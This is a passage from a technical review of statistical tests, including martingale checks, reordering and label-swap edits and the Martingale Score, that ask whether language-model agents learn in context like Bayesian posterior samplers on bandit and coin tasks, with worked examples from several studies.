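For the coins and the normal draws, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations and stated that they were independent and came from the same distribution. The model then continued the list, usually 200 separate times. Each continuation was either half or twice as long as the real data. The models, all from 2023 or earlier, were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

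Write zᵢ for the i-th simulated result in a sequence, m for the length of the sequence and J for the number of sequences. The first statistic compares the two halves of each simulated sequence:

T₁ = (2 / Jm) × Σ over sequences Σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ₊ₘ/₂)], with i running from 1 to m/2

For coin tosses, g(z) is just z, so T₁ is the success rate in the first half minus the success rate in the second half. It should be close to zero. A negative value means that the model simulated more successes in the second half. For the normal draws, the tests also used g(z) = z², which can reveal a change in spread.

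The second statistic looks at how results within a sequence are related:

T₂ = (1 / Jm) × Σ over sequences Σᵢ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

T₂ compares how often a success comes right after another success with how often one comes k tosses later. Under the standard Bayesian model, the gap between tosses makes no difference. For arm A, any two simulated pulls should both be successes with probability 0.476. A model that produces streaks gives a positive T₂, and one that alternates too much gives a negative one. Small errors matter more here because a Bayesian's uncertainty about the success rate appears in the correlations between results. After 50 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior variance is only about 0.005, so an error of that size in the correlations would make the estimate of uncertainty meaningless. Falck and colleagues therefore accept errors in T₂ only if they are small compared with 1/n,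 where n is the number of real observations.

The third statistic, T₃, measures uncertainty. Each simulated sequence gives an estimate of the success rate, and T₃ is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those estimates. It should shrink as the number of real observations, n, grows. For a Bayesian with a well-behaved prior, T₃² falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

In a finite sample, none of these numbers exactly equals its ideal value. Falck and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model with a uniform prior on the coin's success rate. For T₁ and T₂, they repeated it 300 times and took the range that covered 95% of the results. An LLM fails if its statistic lies outside that range. The choice of prior barely affects the range. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with the pessimistic Beta(1, 11) changed it by about 0.0001. A failure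 is therefore evidence against a large family of Bayesian models, but a pass doesn't show which prior the LLM has.

If the model can tell its own simulated data from the real observations, it may have good reason to treat the two differently. GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface that labels who wrote each piece of text, so Falck and colleagues requested one result at a time and moved it into the user's part of the prompt. An LLM agent's history often labels tool results and the model's own text separately too, so anyone testing an agent would have to present simulated results in the same form as real ones.

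### Short sequences mostly pass and long ones drift

On coin tosses with short simulated sequences, most models stayed within the reference ranges. The main exceptions were GPT-4, when the success rate was 0.3 or 0.5, and the smaller GPT-3, which was known to be poor at in-context learning. Failures became more common when the simulated sequences were twice as long as the real data. Falck and colleagues also tried sequences ten times as long with the open models, and these drifted further, with successes becoming more and more frequent.

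Part of the contrast may come from the test itself, which is more sensitive on longer sequences. With 200 sequences of fair tosses, chance alone gives T₁ a 95% range of about ±0.028 at 25 tosses per sequence and about ±0.014 at 100. A drift of two percentage points between the halves would therefore usually pass the test at 25 tosses and usually fail it at 100. So a model that passes on short sequences could still have a small drift.

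The models did worse on the other tasks. With normal data centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, even on short sequences. GPT-3.5's simulated values showed no clear drift, but their variance was 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.680 to 0.742). A Bayesian who knows that the data have variance 1 must predict a variance of at least 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it, so GPT-3.5 was using the wrong likelihood. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference model.

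Falck and colleagues tested T₃ on short sequences of fair coin flips, a setting where the models had roughly passed the other checks. As the data grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations and too uncertain with many. A strong prior near the true rate of heads could explain the overconfidence, but it would also keep the uncertainty small with many observations, so no single prior seems to explain both errors.

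GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models trained to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training made the models less Bayesian. This is plausible and fits other findings that instruction training harms calibration, but with so few models, it's hard to rule out other differences between them as the cause. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 simulated coin sequences brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

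Two design choices favoured the models. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences fairly short because, in early trials, long ones often went badly wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. They also removed outlying sequences before computing T₁ and T₂. Both choices are reasonable for testing whether the models are approximately Bayesian, but they make a pass weaker evidence that a model is Bayesian and a failure stronger evidence that it isn't. Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in LLMs is Bayesian. This seems right for the exact version of the hypothesis. The posterior alignment assumption behind RAFA allows no error on any history, so one clear failure rules it out for that model. The evidence against approximately Bayesian behaviour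 on coin tosses over a few dozen steps is much weaker.

They say the main limitation of their work is that the data are artificial. The data were simple enough to allow an exact reference, but an agent's history is usually a long mixture of text, tool output and earlier reasoning.

### Comparing simulated data with real data

The tests so far compare a model only with itself or with a reference model. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use simulated sequences to ask whether a model suits the data it has been given. They assume exchangeability, at least approximately, and don't test it. Their procedure has four steps:

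1. Start from the real examples and let the model extend them with simulated ones. The extended data set stands in for one draw from the posterior.
2. Have the model generate a fresh batch of examples from the extended data set.
3. Compute the model's average log loss on the fresh batch and on real examples held back for testing.
4. Repeat, and record how often the loss on the fresh batch is at least as high as the loss on the real examples.

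The recorded share is a p-value. If it is very low, the real data are far less probable under the model than the data it generates, and Jesson and colleagues predict that the model can't do the task.

In the language experiments, Llama 2 7B was good at judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic, but performed close to chance on two harder tasks, including deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. With 20 repetitions and ten simulated examples each, the p-value separated the easy tasks from the hard ones better than chance at every threshold tested. A version that skipped step 1 to save compute also generally worked, except with few examples and strict thresholds. The full version was better at identifying tasks the model couldn't do, and on synthetic regression problems it also indicated whether the model had enough examples.

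They also trained a small network on data from a known Bayesian regression model and compared its p-values with exact ones. With two simulated examples, the network's p-values were close to those from the version that needs less computation. With 100, they were much closer to those from the exact posterior. This supports the idea that long simulated sequences can replace draws from a posterior, at least in a network trained on data from the model it has to imitate.

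This check can find some faults that the martingale test can't. An agent with the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 9) on arm B passes the martingale test because its beliefs are coherent. If B gives a reward half the time, the agent's average log loss on real pulls is about 1.20 before it has learned anything, compared with about 0.33 on results drawn from its first prediction. With enough held-back pulls, the p-value would be close to zero. But the agent can only collect this data by pulling B, which a pessimistic agent seldom does.

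### Asking the same question a hundred times

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale test to multiple-choice questions instead of coins. The model is prompted to answer the same question 100 times in one reply, one letter per line, according to the probability it assigns to each option. With only four or five options, the probabilities can be read directly from the model at each step, so the drift doesn't have to be estimated from samples alone. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on three question sets.

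On a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Collecting a few answers in separate calls and putting them in the prompt as "seeds" reduced this early drift. So did fine-tuning the model so that its predictions for the next answer matched its predictions for answers up to six steps ahead. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in both models and on all three question sets, and combining it with seeds worked best.

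The paper interprets the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which the model doesn't reach immediately. The paper's accuracy figures make this interpretation hard to accept. The table gives Llama's results on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
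| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the long run of answers was much less accurate than a single direct answer, so the model had settled, but apparently not on its best judgement. Seeds reduced drift and restored accuracy, but calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. On TinyMMLU, a small set of exam-style questions, seeds lowered calibration error. The paper acknowledges that the martingale property is necessary for a Bayesian interpretation but doesn't guarantee good calibration.

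This set-up is also limited as evidence about learning, because the prompt tells the model to draw every answer independently and ignore its earlier answers. A model that obeyed perfectly would give the same probabilities at every step, so the lack of drift would not show how it updates on the results of a pull. The study is therefore better evidence about the stability of repeated answers than about posteriors. A settled average is also a weaker finding than the martingale property, which requires the predictions to stay level on average from every history, not only from the start.

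### Predictors that pass without being right

Each row of the next table describes a way of predicting arm A's outcomes after three successes and one failure. The last column gives the distribution of success rates that long sequences simulated that way would produce.

| Predictor | Now | After a success | After a failure | Average | Simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian, prior Beta(1, 1) | 2/3 | 5/7 | 4/7 | 2/3 | Beta(4, 2) |
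| Pessimist, prior Beta(1, 9) | 2/7 | 1/3 | 4/15 | 2/7 | Beta(4, 10) |
| Counts every result twice | 7/10 | 3/4 | 7/12 | 7/10 | Beta(3.5, 1.5) |
| Raw share of successes | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/4 | Beta(3, 1) |
| Always predicts 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Always 1/2 |
| Uses only the last four pulls, the oldest a success | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.61 | Not a posterior |

Only the last predictor fails the test. It drops an old result when it adds a new one, so its predictions can drift even when the new result is simulated. The test can therefore detect one of the six faults in the previous section, an agent that ignores the older part of its history, but the halfway predictor shows that the test can miss a milder form of forgetting.

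The predictor that counts every result twice surprisingly passes the test. Its predictions are identical to those of a correct Bayesian with the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), so in this case no test of predictions alone can tell a wrong likelihood from a different prior. The agent's actions might reveal the difference. If it draws success rates from the posterior it gets by double counting, Beta(7, 3), they will vary less than draws from Beta(3.5, 1.5), the posterior its predictions imply.

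A predictor that always predicts 1/2 never learns from the data but passes T₁ and T₂ at any length. T₃ would also have trouble detecting it. When the simulated sequences are half as long as the real data, the randomness of the tosses accounts for about two-thirds of the variance that a correct Bayesian shows on a fair coin. The constant predictor has the same randomness, so its spread shrinks at the right rate and is only about 18% too low. The p-value of Jesson and colleagues would also fail to detect it. The constant predictor has a log loss of ln 2 on every possible result, so its loss on real data equals its loss on simulated data even if the arm succeeds 90% of the time. Comparing the number of successes instead of the log loss would reveal the difference.

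Very long simulated sequences would also expose the constant predictor, because its success rate would be 1/2 every time, with no uncertainty left. But the language models drifted on long sequences, and the sequences on which they mostly passed were too short to clearly distinguish a model with the right amount of uncertainty from one with none.

A model that predicts with the raw share of successes does learn from data, and statisticians use this rule. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) describes the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, as predictive resampling from the observed frequencies. The result is close to the correct posterior when there is plenty of data, but an agent that uses it with very little data can perform very badly. If arm B fails on its first pull, the raw share is 0, every simulated pull of B fails, and the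 martingale posterior puts all its probability on a success rate of 0. An agent that sampled from this posterior would pass the martingale test in every round, but it would never pull B again once A had succeeded. If B were the better arm, the agent's regret would grow in proportion to T.

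## Which changes to the history should leave the agent's choice unchanged?

The halfway predictor passes the martingale test at every history, even though it gives recent results too much weight. A researcher can catch this kind of fault by making edits to the history that carry no information and checking whether the agent's choices change. For the pulls of a single arm, de Finetti's theorem shows which edits carry no information.

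### De Finetti's theorem

In symbols, a sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable, at every length, if and only if some prior p(θ) gives

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | θ) × … × p(yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ for every n

Any Bayesian model whose results are independent given θ is exchangeable, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The converse is more surprising. If a predictor is exchangeable over an unlimited sequence of successes and failures, it predicts as if it had a prior over a hidden success rate θ, even if nobody built one in. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models, using a small transformer trained on artificial documents with words in random order. A linear classifier could identify a document's main topic from the transformer's activations 83% of the time in the easiest setting, compared with 87% for a standard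 statistical topic model. Real text isn't exchangeable, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

The condition "at every length" is necessary. If someone draws both balls from an urn with one white and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, but no prior over a fixed rate can make the two draws always differ. This problem doesn't arise for an arm that can always be pulled again.

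Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, list two conditions that exchangeable predictions must meet. Reordering the earlier examples must not change the next prediction, and neither must averaging over simulated answers, which is the martingale property. For successes and failures, the two conditions together are also sufficient. Write p for the current prediction, p₊ for the prediction after a success and p₋ for the one after a failure. The martingale property, p × p₊ + (1 − p) × p₋ = p, rearranges to

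(1 − p) × p₋ = p × (1 − p₊)

A failure followed by a success is as probable as a success followed by a failure. If later predictions don't depend on the order either, swapping any two neighbouring results leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any order, so all orders of the same results are equally probable.

Neither condition is enough alone. The halfway predictor fails the reordering test because it predicts a 3/8 chance of success after a success and then a failure, but 5/8 after a failure and then a success. Another predictor might give probability 0.9 to whichever result has occurred more often and 0.5 to each when they are tied. Its predictions don't depend on order, but when successes lead by one, its average next prediction for success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 instead of 0.9.

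### An agent's history is different

The theorem covers the results from one arm. An agent's whole history isn't exchangeable, because its actions depend on earlier rewards. Suppose a posterior sampler with uniform priors plays two rounds. The history "A succeeds, then B fails" has probability 1/24, because after A's success the agent picks B only a third of the time. Reversing the order to "B fails, then A succeeds" doubles the probability to 1/12, because after B's failure the agent picks A two-thirds of the time.

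The posterior is the same after both histories. The probability of a history, given the environment, is

p(h | θ) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | history before round t) × p(yₜ | θ, aₜ)

The first factor depends on the order but doesn't contain θ, since the agent chose without seeing θ. It therefore cancels when we normalize the posterior. In a bandit with fixed rates, the posterior depends on the history only through each arm's number of successes and failures, and so does each arm's probability of being best.

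The same is true of a greedy agent's choices, and of the Bayes-optimal policy's if the number of remaining rounds stays the same. So the tests can show that an agent isn't using the posterior properly, but an agent can pass them without sampling from the posterior.

### Reordering the rounds

In the running example, arm A has three successes and one failure, and arm B has one of each. These six rounds have 120 distinct orders, and a posterior sampler picks A with probability 5/7 after any of them. If an agent samples correctly but uses only the last three rounds, its probability of picking A depends on the order. It is 80% when the history ends with A's three successes, but only 30% when it ends with A's failure and B's two results.

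A researcher can test this by giving the agent the same rounds in several orders and comparing its action frequencies. With 200 calls per order, a difference between two orders has to be about nine percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Reading the action probabilities directly from the model avoids this sampling noise.

The prompt has to renumber the rounds. It also has to leave out the model's earlier written reasoning, because a remark like "B has just failed again" may be false in the new order. The test therefore uses a tidier history than many agents have in practice.

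### When order does carry information

Reordering the history is a fair test only if the environment stays the same. If an arm's success rate drifts, recent pulls reveal more about its current rate than old ones, so a good agent's choice should depend on the order. Unless the prompt says the rates are fixed, a model that favours recent results may just be allowing for drift.

Order also matters when a task has states. Suppose a machine moves between states X and Y with fixed but unknown probabilities. The sequences X X Y X Y and X Y X X Y both start in X and contain the same moves (one from X to X, two from X to Y, and one from Y to X), so they are equally probable whatever those probabilities are. The sequence X X X Y Y has the same number of Xs and Ys but different moves, so it gives different evidence about the probabilities.

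A sequence is Markov exchangeable if its probability depends only on the starting state and the number of moves of each kind. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such sequences in 1980, provided that the process keeps returning to its starting state. The hidden quantity is now a table Q of transition probabilities instead of a single success rate. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, train small transformers on sequences of this kind. A perfectly trained one would predict with the posterior

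p(Q | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(Q) × Q(y₁, y₂) × … × Q(yₙ₋₁, yₙ)

where Q(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′.

For an agent in a Markov decision process, the counts must also include actions and rewards. If every episode starts afresh in the same environment, the easiest edit is to reorder whole episodes. Within an episode, a researcher can swap two adjacent stretches that both begin and end in the same state.

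### How much does order sensitivity cost?

Language models do respond to order when they shouldn't. A 2026 analysis of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, argues that this doesn't simply refute the Bayesian account, because the cost of the order effects can be measured. (The 2026 text differs from a 2025 version of the same work.)

The measurement starts from an identity. Write bₜ for the exact Bayesian prediction of result t and qₜ for the model's prediction. If the results come from the Bayesian model, then

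expected total log loss of the model − expected total log loss of the Bayesian = Σₜ E[KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)]

This is just the definition of KL divergence, added up over the results.

The cost then splits into two parts. Write q^g for the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ for its average prediction over all orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q^g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the order-averaging gain, the log loss that a predictor would save by averaging its predictions over orders instead of using one order. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For example, if the correct prediction is 2/3 and a model predicts 3/4 in one order and 7/12 in the other, the average is correct, so J is all of the model's excess log loss. That is only about 0.023 bits, even though the two predictions differ by about 17 percentage points.

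With 256 examples of success-or-failure data, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on the next result was 0.020 bits higher than that of a Bayesian with the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. For data with four possible values, the excess was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Averaging the success-or-failure predictions over different orders of the examples left them only 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits from the Bayesian's, so about nine-tenths of the excess seems to come from order. This last comparison used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which matters little for such small differences.

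The posterior is narrow after 256 results, so even these small numbers can correspond to errors that are large relative to its width. For small errors, the KL divergence in natural units is roughly the squared error divided by twice the variance of a single result, and the posterior variance is about 1/256 of the single-result variance. An excess of 0.020 bits therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 posterior standard deviations, or eight percentage points for an arm that gives a reward half the time. For the larger model, the error is about 2 standard deviations. Averaging over orders reduces both errors to less than one standard deviation. Estimating how much regret such errors would cause requires a separate calculation.

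The analysis also tested whether a non-Bayesian rule, the raw share of successes, explains the predictions equally well. This rule can make an agent abandon an arm after one failure. With four examples, the order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw share by 0.134 bits for the smaller model and 0.147 for the larger. The gap was about 0.007 bits at 16 examples and essentially vanished at 256, where the two rules nearly coincide, so the evidence against the raw-share rule comes from short histories. A second rule, which adds one to each count, came much closer to the models' predictions, but it is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

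A further experiment kept the smaller model's weights and the text fixed but restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, so the model could no longer use them to tell early examples from late ones. Across 64 prompts in 16 orders each, this cut the variance due to order about 21-fold. Log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, so the predictions became more consistent but slightly worse. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised log loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

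A less drastic remedy is to shuffle the examples and average the predictions. Jayasekera and colleagues do this to make a model's predictions approximately exchangeable. An agent that samples its actions can get the same effect without extra calls. If the program shuffles the rounds anew before each call, the action frequencies equal the average over orders. The agent then passes the reordering test by construction, but shuffling doesn't correct a wrong prior or likelihood.

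Under a stricter reading, any systematic order effect shows that the model isn't computing the posterior. The 2026 analysis agrees that such effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, and claims only that the predictions are competitive. Falck and colleagues tolerate only errors that are small compared with the remaining uncertainty, and Qwen2.5's predictions from a single order look too inaccurate by that standard. The stricter reading seems more relevant to an agent, because posterior sampling depends on the remaining uncertainty. The agent also sees its history in only one order, which its own choices helped to produce, so a good average over random orders may not describe its situation.

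### Swapping the arms' labels

A prior is symmetric if it treats the arms alike, as two independent uniform priors do. Swapping the letters A and B throughout the history then swaps the arms' posteriors, so a posterior sampler satisfies

P(choose A | h) = P(choose B | h with the letters swapped)

The agent should choose the arm with three successes and one failure 5/7 of the time, whichever letter labels that arm. Before any pulls, it should choose each letter half the time.

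*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 two equally good arms called X and Y, so total reward didn't reveal that the models almost always chose X first. The study's standard for an unbiased learner is an even split of choices, but a posterior sampler needn't meet it within a single run. After one success on X, it picks X again with probability 2/3. The preference for X before any results is much better evidence of a fault than an uneven split.

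A bias towards X could be a preference for the letter or for whichever arm the prompt lists first. To separate these explanations, Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order of the actions in their repeated games, and the extra probability stayed on the letter A. Adding the model's estimate of its opponent's strategy to the prompt in words removed much of the bias.

Labels with meanings can have a much larger effect. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) used three arms with fixed, noise-free rewards, so a single pull of the best arm reveals its exact reward. Changing only the arms' labels moved LLM agents from near-optimal to near-worst behaviour. An agent that expects more from an arm called "jackpot" may still be coherent, with an asymmetric prior. Such a prior can be useful when names are informative, but if they are arbitrary, it is the wrong prior for the regret bound.

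Repeating the swap with longer histories can help to distinguish a prior from a fixed preference for a letter. An ordinary prior's influence fades as both arms' records grow, while the preference remains. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) randomised the labels in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. Randomising makes such a preference cancel out across runs but does not remove it from any run, so researchers have to compare the results label by label to detect it.

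### Changing who made the choices

An agent's own choices are not evidence about the arms, because the agent made them using only the history and chance. A person's choices may be evidence, since that person may know which arm is better. A model trained on text by knowledgeable people learns to make this inference and may wrongly apply it to its own actions.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns to give each box a probability of 1/2. When it sees the expert choose box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But if the model samples its own choice from that prediction and gets box 1, it treats the choice as the expert's and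 becomes certain that the prize is there, although the probability is still 1/2.

The mistake adds one factor per round to Bayes' rule:

- Correct: p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ₜ p(yₜ | θ, aₜ)
- Deluded: p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | θ) × p(yₜ | θ, aₜ)

In causal inference terms, the correct version treats the agent's action as an intervention. The agent set the action itself, so the action carries no information about its usual causes.

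In the running example, the agent has pulled A four times and B twice. Suppose it treats these pulls as choices by an expert who picks the better arm 75% of the time. Each pull then multiplies the odds in favour of the pulled arm by three. Because A has two more pulls than B, the odds that A is better rise from 5:2 to 45:2, and the agent picks A 96% of the time instead of 71%.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. From these numbers, one can calculate how a pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any one other arm:

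| How the agent treats its own choice | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As an intervention | × 3 | ÷ 3 |
| As the expert's choice | × 18 | × 2 |

With the mistake, even a failure doubles the odds in favour of the arm just pulled, so more pulls of a bad arm make the delusion worse. The deluded agent settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs, while the agent with the correct update ended mostly on the best arm in all three of its runs. Six runs can only illustrate the problem, but the table shows why it happens.

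If the agent updates correctly, sampling from its prediction of the expert's next action is a form of posterior sampling. It is equivalent to drawing a possible environment and doing what the expert would do there. This matches the report's definition only if the expert always picks the best action. The expert in the five-armed example errs 40% of the time, so an agent that imitates it keeps making mistakes even when it knows the best arm.

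Training can prevent self-delusion. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the agent acts, an expert gives the action it would have taken instead, and the agent is trained with log loss to predict the expert's action. The decision-pretrained transformer learns from similar labels. But the method needs an expert who knows the hidden environment and can respond to the agent's history. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little when observations reveal the hidden facts clearly enough, but they describe learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. An LLM's pretraining text consists largely of such records.

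A posterior sampler has the same action frequencies whether it is told that it chose the earlier arms or that a fixed schedule did. To test for this, a researcher keeps every pull and reward the same and changes only that statement. Saying that another player chose the arms is a less reliable control, because that player might have known something about them.

Schubert and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, a 2023 model, by comparing "you played" with "someone else played" in a single history. They fitted a rule in which an estimate moves towards each new reward by a fraction called the learning rate. For the model's own pulls, the rate was 0.35 after better-than-expected results and 0.08 after worse-than-expected ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, an estimate of 0.5 would rise to 0.675 after a success but fall only to 0.46 after a failure. For the other player's pulls, a single rate for both kinds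 of result fitted best.

The asymmetry in learning rates does not necessarily mean the agent failed the test. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained specifically on these tasks, and such training tends to produce nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. Researchers infer the learning rates from choices, and a nearly optimal agent's choices can apparently produce the same asymmetry. Comparing the agent's next choice after two histories that differ only in the change being tested would avoid this problem.

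*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) made a more direct comparison, using questions instead of bandits. The model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. When the prompt attributed the answer to another LLM, showing it had no statistically significant effect. The model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A model that mistook its own answer for an expert's would have no obvious reason to ignore another model's answer, so the result looks more like a tendency to stay consistent than like self-delusion. In a bandit, the same tendency would make an agent stay too long with the arm it chose first.

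## Are the agent's belief changes predictable in advance?

If a model tends to keep its first answer, an observer can partly predict how its beliefs will change. A coherent agent's belief changes can't be predicted this way. If the agent expected the next result to raise its estimate of an arm on average, it should have raised the estimate already. This is the martingale property again, but "average" can mean two different things here.

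### Simulated results and real results

In the tests by Falck and colleagues, the language model supplied the next result itself, so the average used the model's own predictions. A researcher can also let the environment supply the result. Write b(h) for the agent's belief after the history h, such as its estimate of an arm's success rate, and p*(y | h) for how often the result y actually follows h in the environments under test. The property then becomes

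Σ p*(y | h) × b(h, y) = b(h)

This version, unlike the simulated one, depends on the agent's predictions matching the environment, so it tests the prior and the likelihood as well as the updating. It holds for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule if the environments come from the agent's own prior. The table compares four agents on arms whose success rates come from a uniform prior.

| Agent and history | Estimate now | Average after a simulated pull | Average after a real pull |
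|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian, one success | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Starts from Beta(1, 9), no pulls yet | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Counts every result twice, one success | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
| Always predicts 1/2, one success | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Real results expose the pessimistic prior and the double counting, but still not the agent that always predicts 1/2.

The average has to cover many environments drawn from the prior, because the rises and falls in a correct Bayesian's estimates cancel only across them. Suppose arm A's true success rate is 0.9 and a correct Bayesian currently estimates it at 2/3. Over repeated runs on this one machine, its estimate would rise to 0.70 on average after the next pull, simply because it is learning. The test remains valid when the agent chooses its own arms, because it makes each choice before it sees the result.

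### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a single number. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The score is the slope, β₁, which is zero on average for a Bayesian. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 changes by five percentage points more, on average, than a belief of 0.3. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move away from the extremes. The usual interpretation is that the agent over-reacts to one piece of evidence, and later evidence moves its belief back.

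A zero slope doesn't prove that the agent is rational. If an agent raised every belief by five points at each step, the slope would be zero and only the intercept, β₀, would reveal the fault.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions covered forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and acceptance decisions for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, or one that told them to argue only for their existing belief. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

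With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. For paper decisions, the reported average of 0.086 matches the average of the absolute values, but the signed average is about 0.057. These slopes are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. If a slope of 0.037 held for ten steps, two beliefs that started 20 points apart would end up about 29 points apart. Debate reduced the effect. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

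In forecasting, probabilities were less accurate when the slope was further from zero. At a slope of about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were worse than answering 1/2 every time. The study didn't establish this link for paper decisions.

These slopes are weak evidence about how the same model would learn from pulling an arm, because no new evidence arrives while the model reasons. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power wouldn't change its belief at all under those conditions. The martingale property is still a reasonable standard for a limited reasoner, since it shouldn't be able to predict where its own reasoning will lead.

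The judge, GPT-4o, is told to give its own opinion as an independent observer, so a positive slope may also partly reflect how it responds to one-sided arguments. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's probabilities with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with the models and 0.72 and 0.88 with the people. This shows that readers agree about the text, but the text may not reflect the model's belief. All three negative slopes in the paper decisions came from the prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which is odd because entrenchment should be strongest there. The negative slopes could arise if the judge's first impression differed from the model's.

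### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a different test in 2021, and Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied it to language models. It compares how much a belief moves with how much the agent's uncertainty falls. For a belief b in a yes-or-no question, followed from step 0 to step T:

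movement = Σₜ (bₜ − bₜ₋₁)²

reduction = b₀(1 − b₀) − b_T(1 − b_T)

A Bayesian's belief movement equals its uncertainty reduction on average. In a single step from b to b′, the martingale property gives E[b′] = b, so the expected movement, E[(b′ − b)²], equals E[b′²] − b². Uncertainty is b(1 − b), so its expected reduction is b(1 − b) − E[b′(1 − b′)], which also equals E[b′²] − b². Summing over steps extends the result to any number of them. A researcher can test this equality without knowing how informative the evidence was, which is useful when nobody can write down a likelihood.

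Suppose an agent's belief that arm A is the better one goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 0.9. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a belief p, falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The belief moved more than twice as much as we would expect from the fall in uncertainty.

Only an average over many paths can count against an agent. This path's excess movement of 0.18 comes entirely from the fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and a Bayesian can have such a fall. Suppose that a Bayesian's belief is at 0.8, and the next piece of evidence has a 0.4 probability of lowering it to 0.5 and a 0.6 probability of settling the question in A's favour. If the question is settled, the movement is 0.04 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.16, so the excess is −0.12. The average excess is therefore 0.4 × 0.18 − 0.6 × 0.12 = 0. A positive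 average over many paths suggests over-reaction, and a negative one suggests entrenchment.

### Measurement error looks like over-reaction

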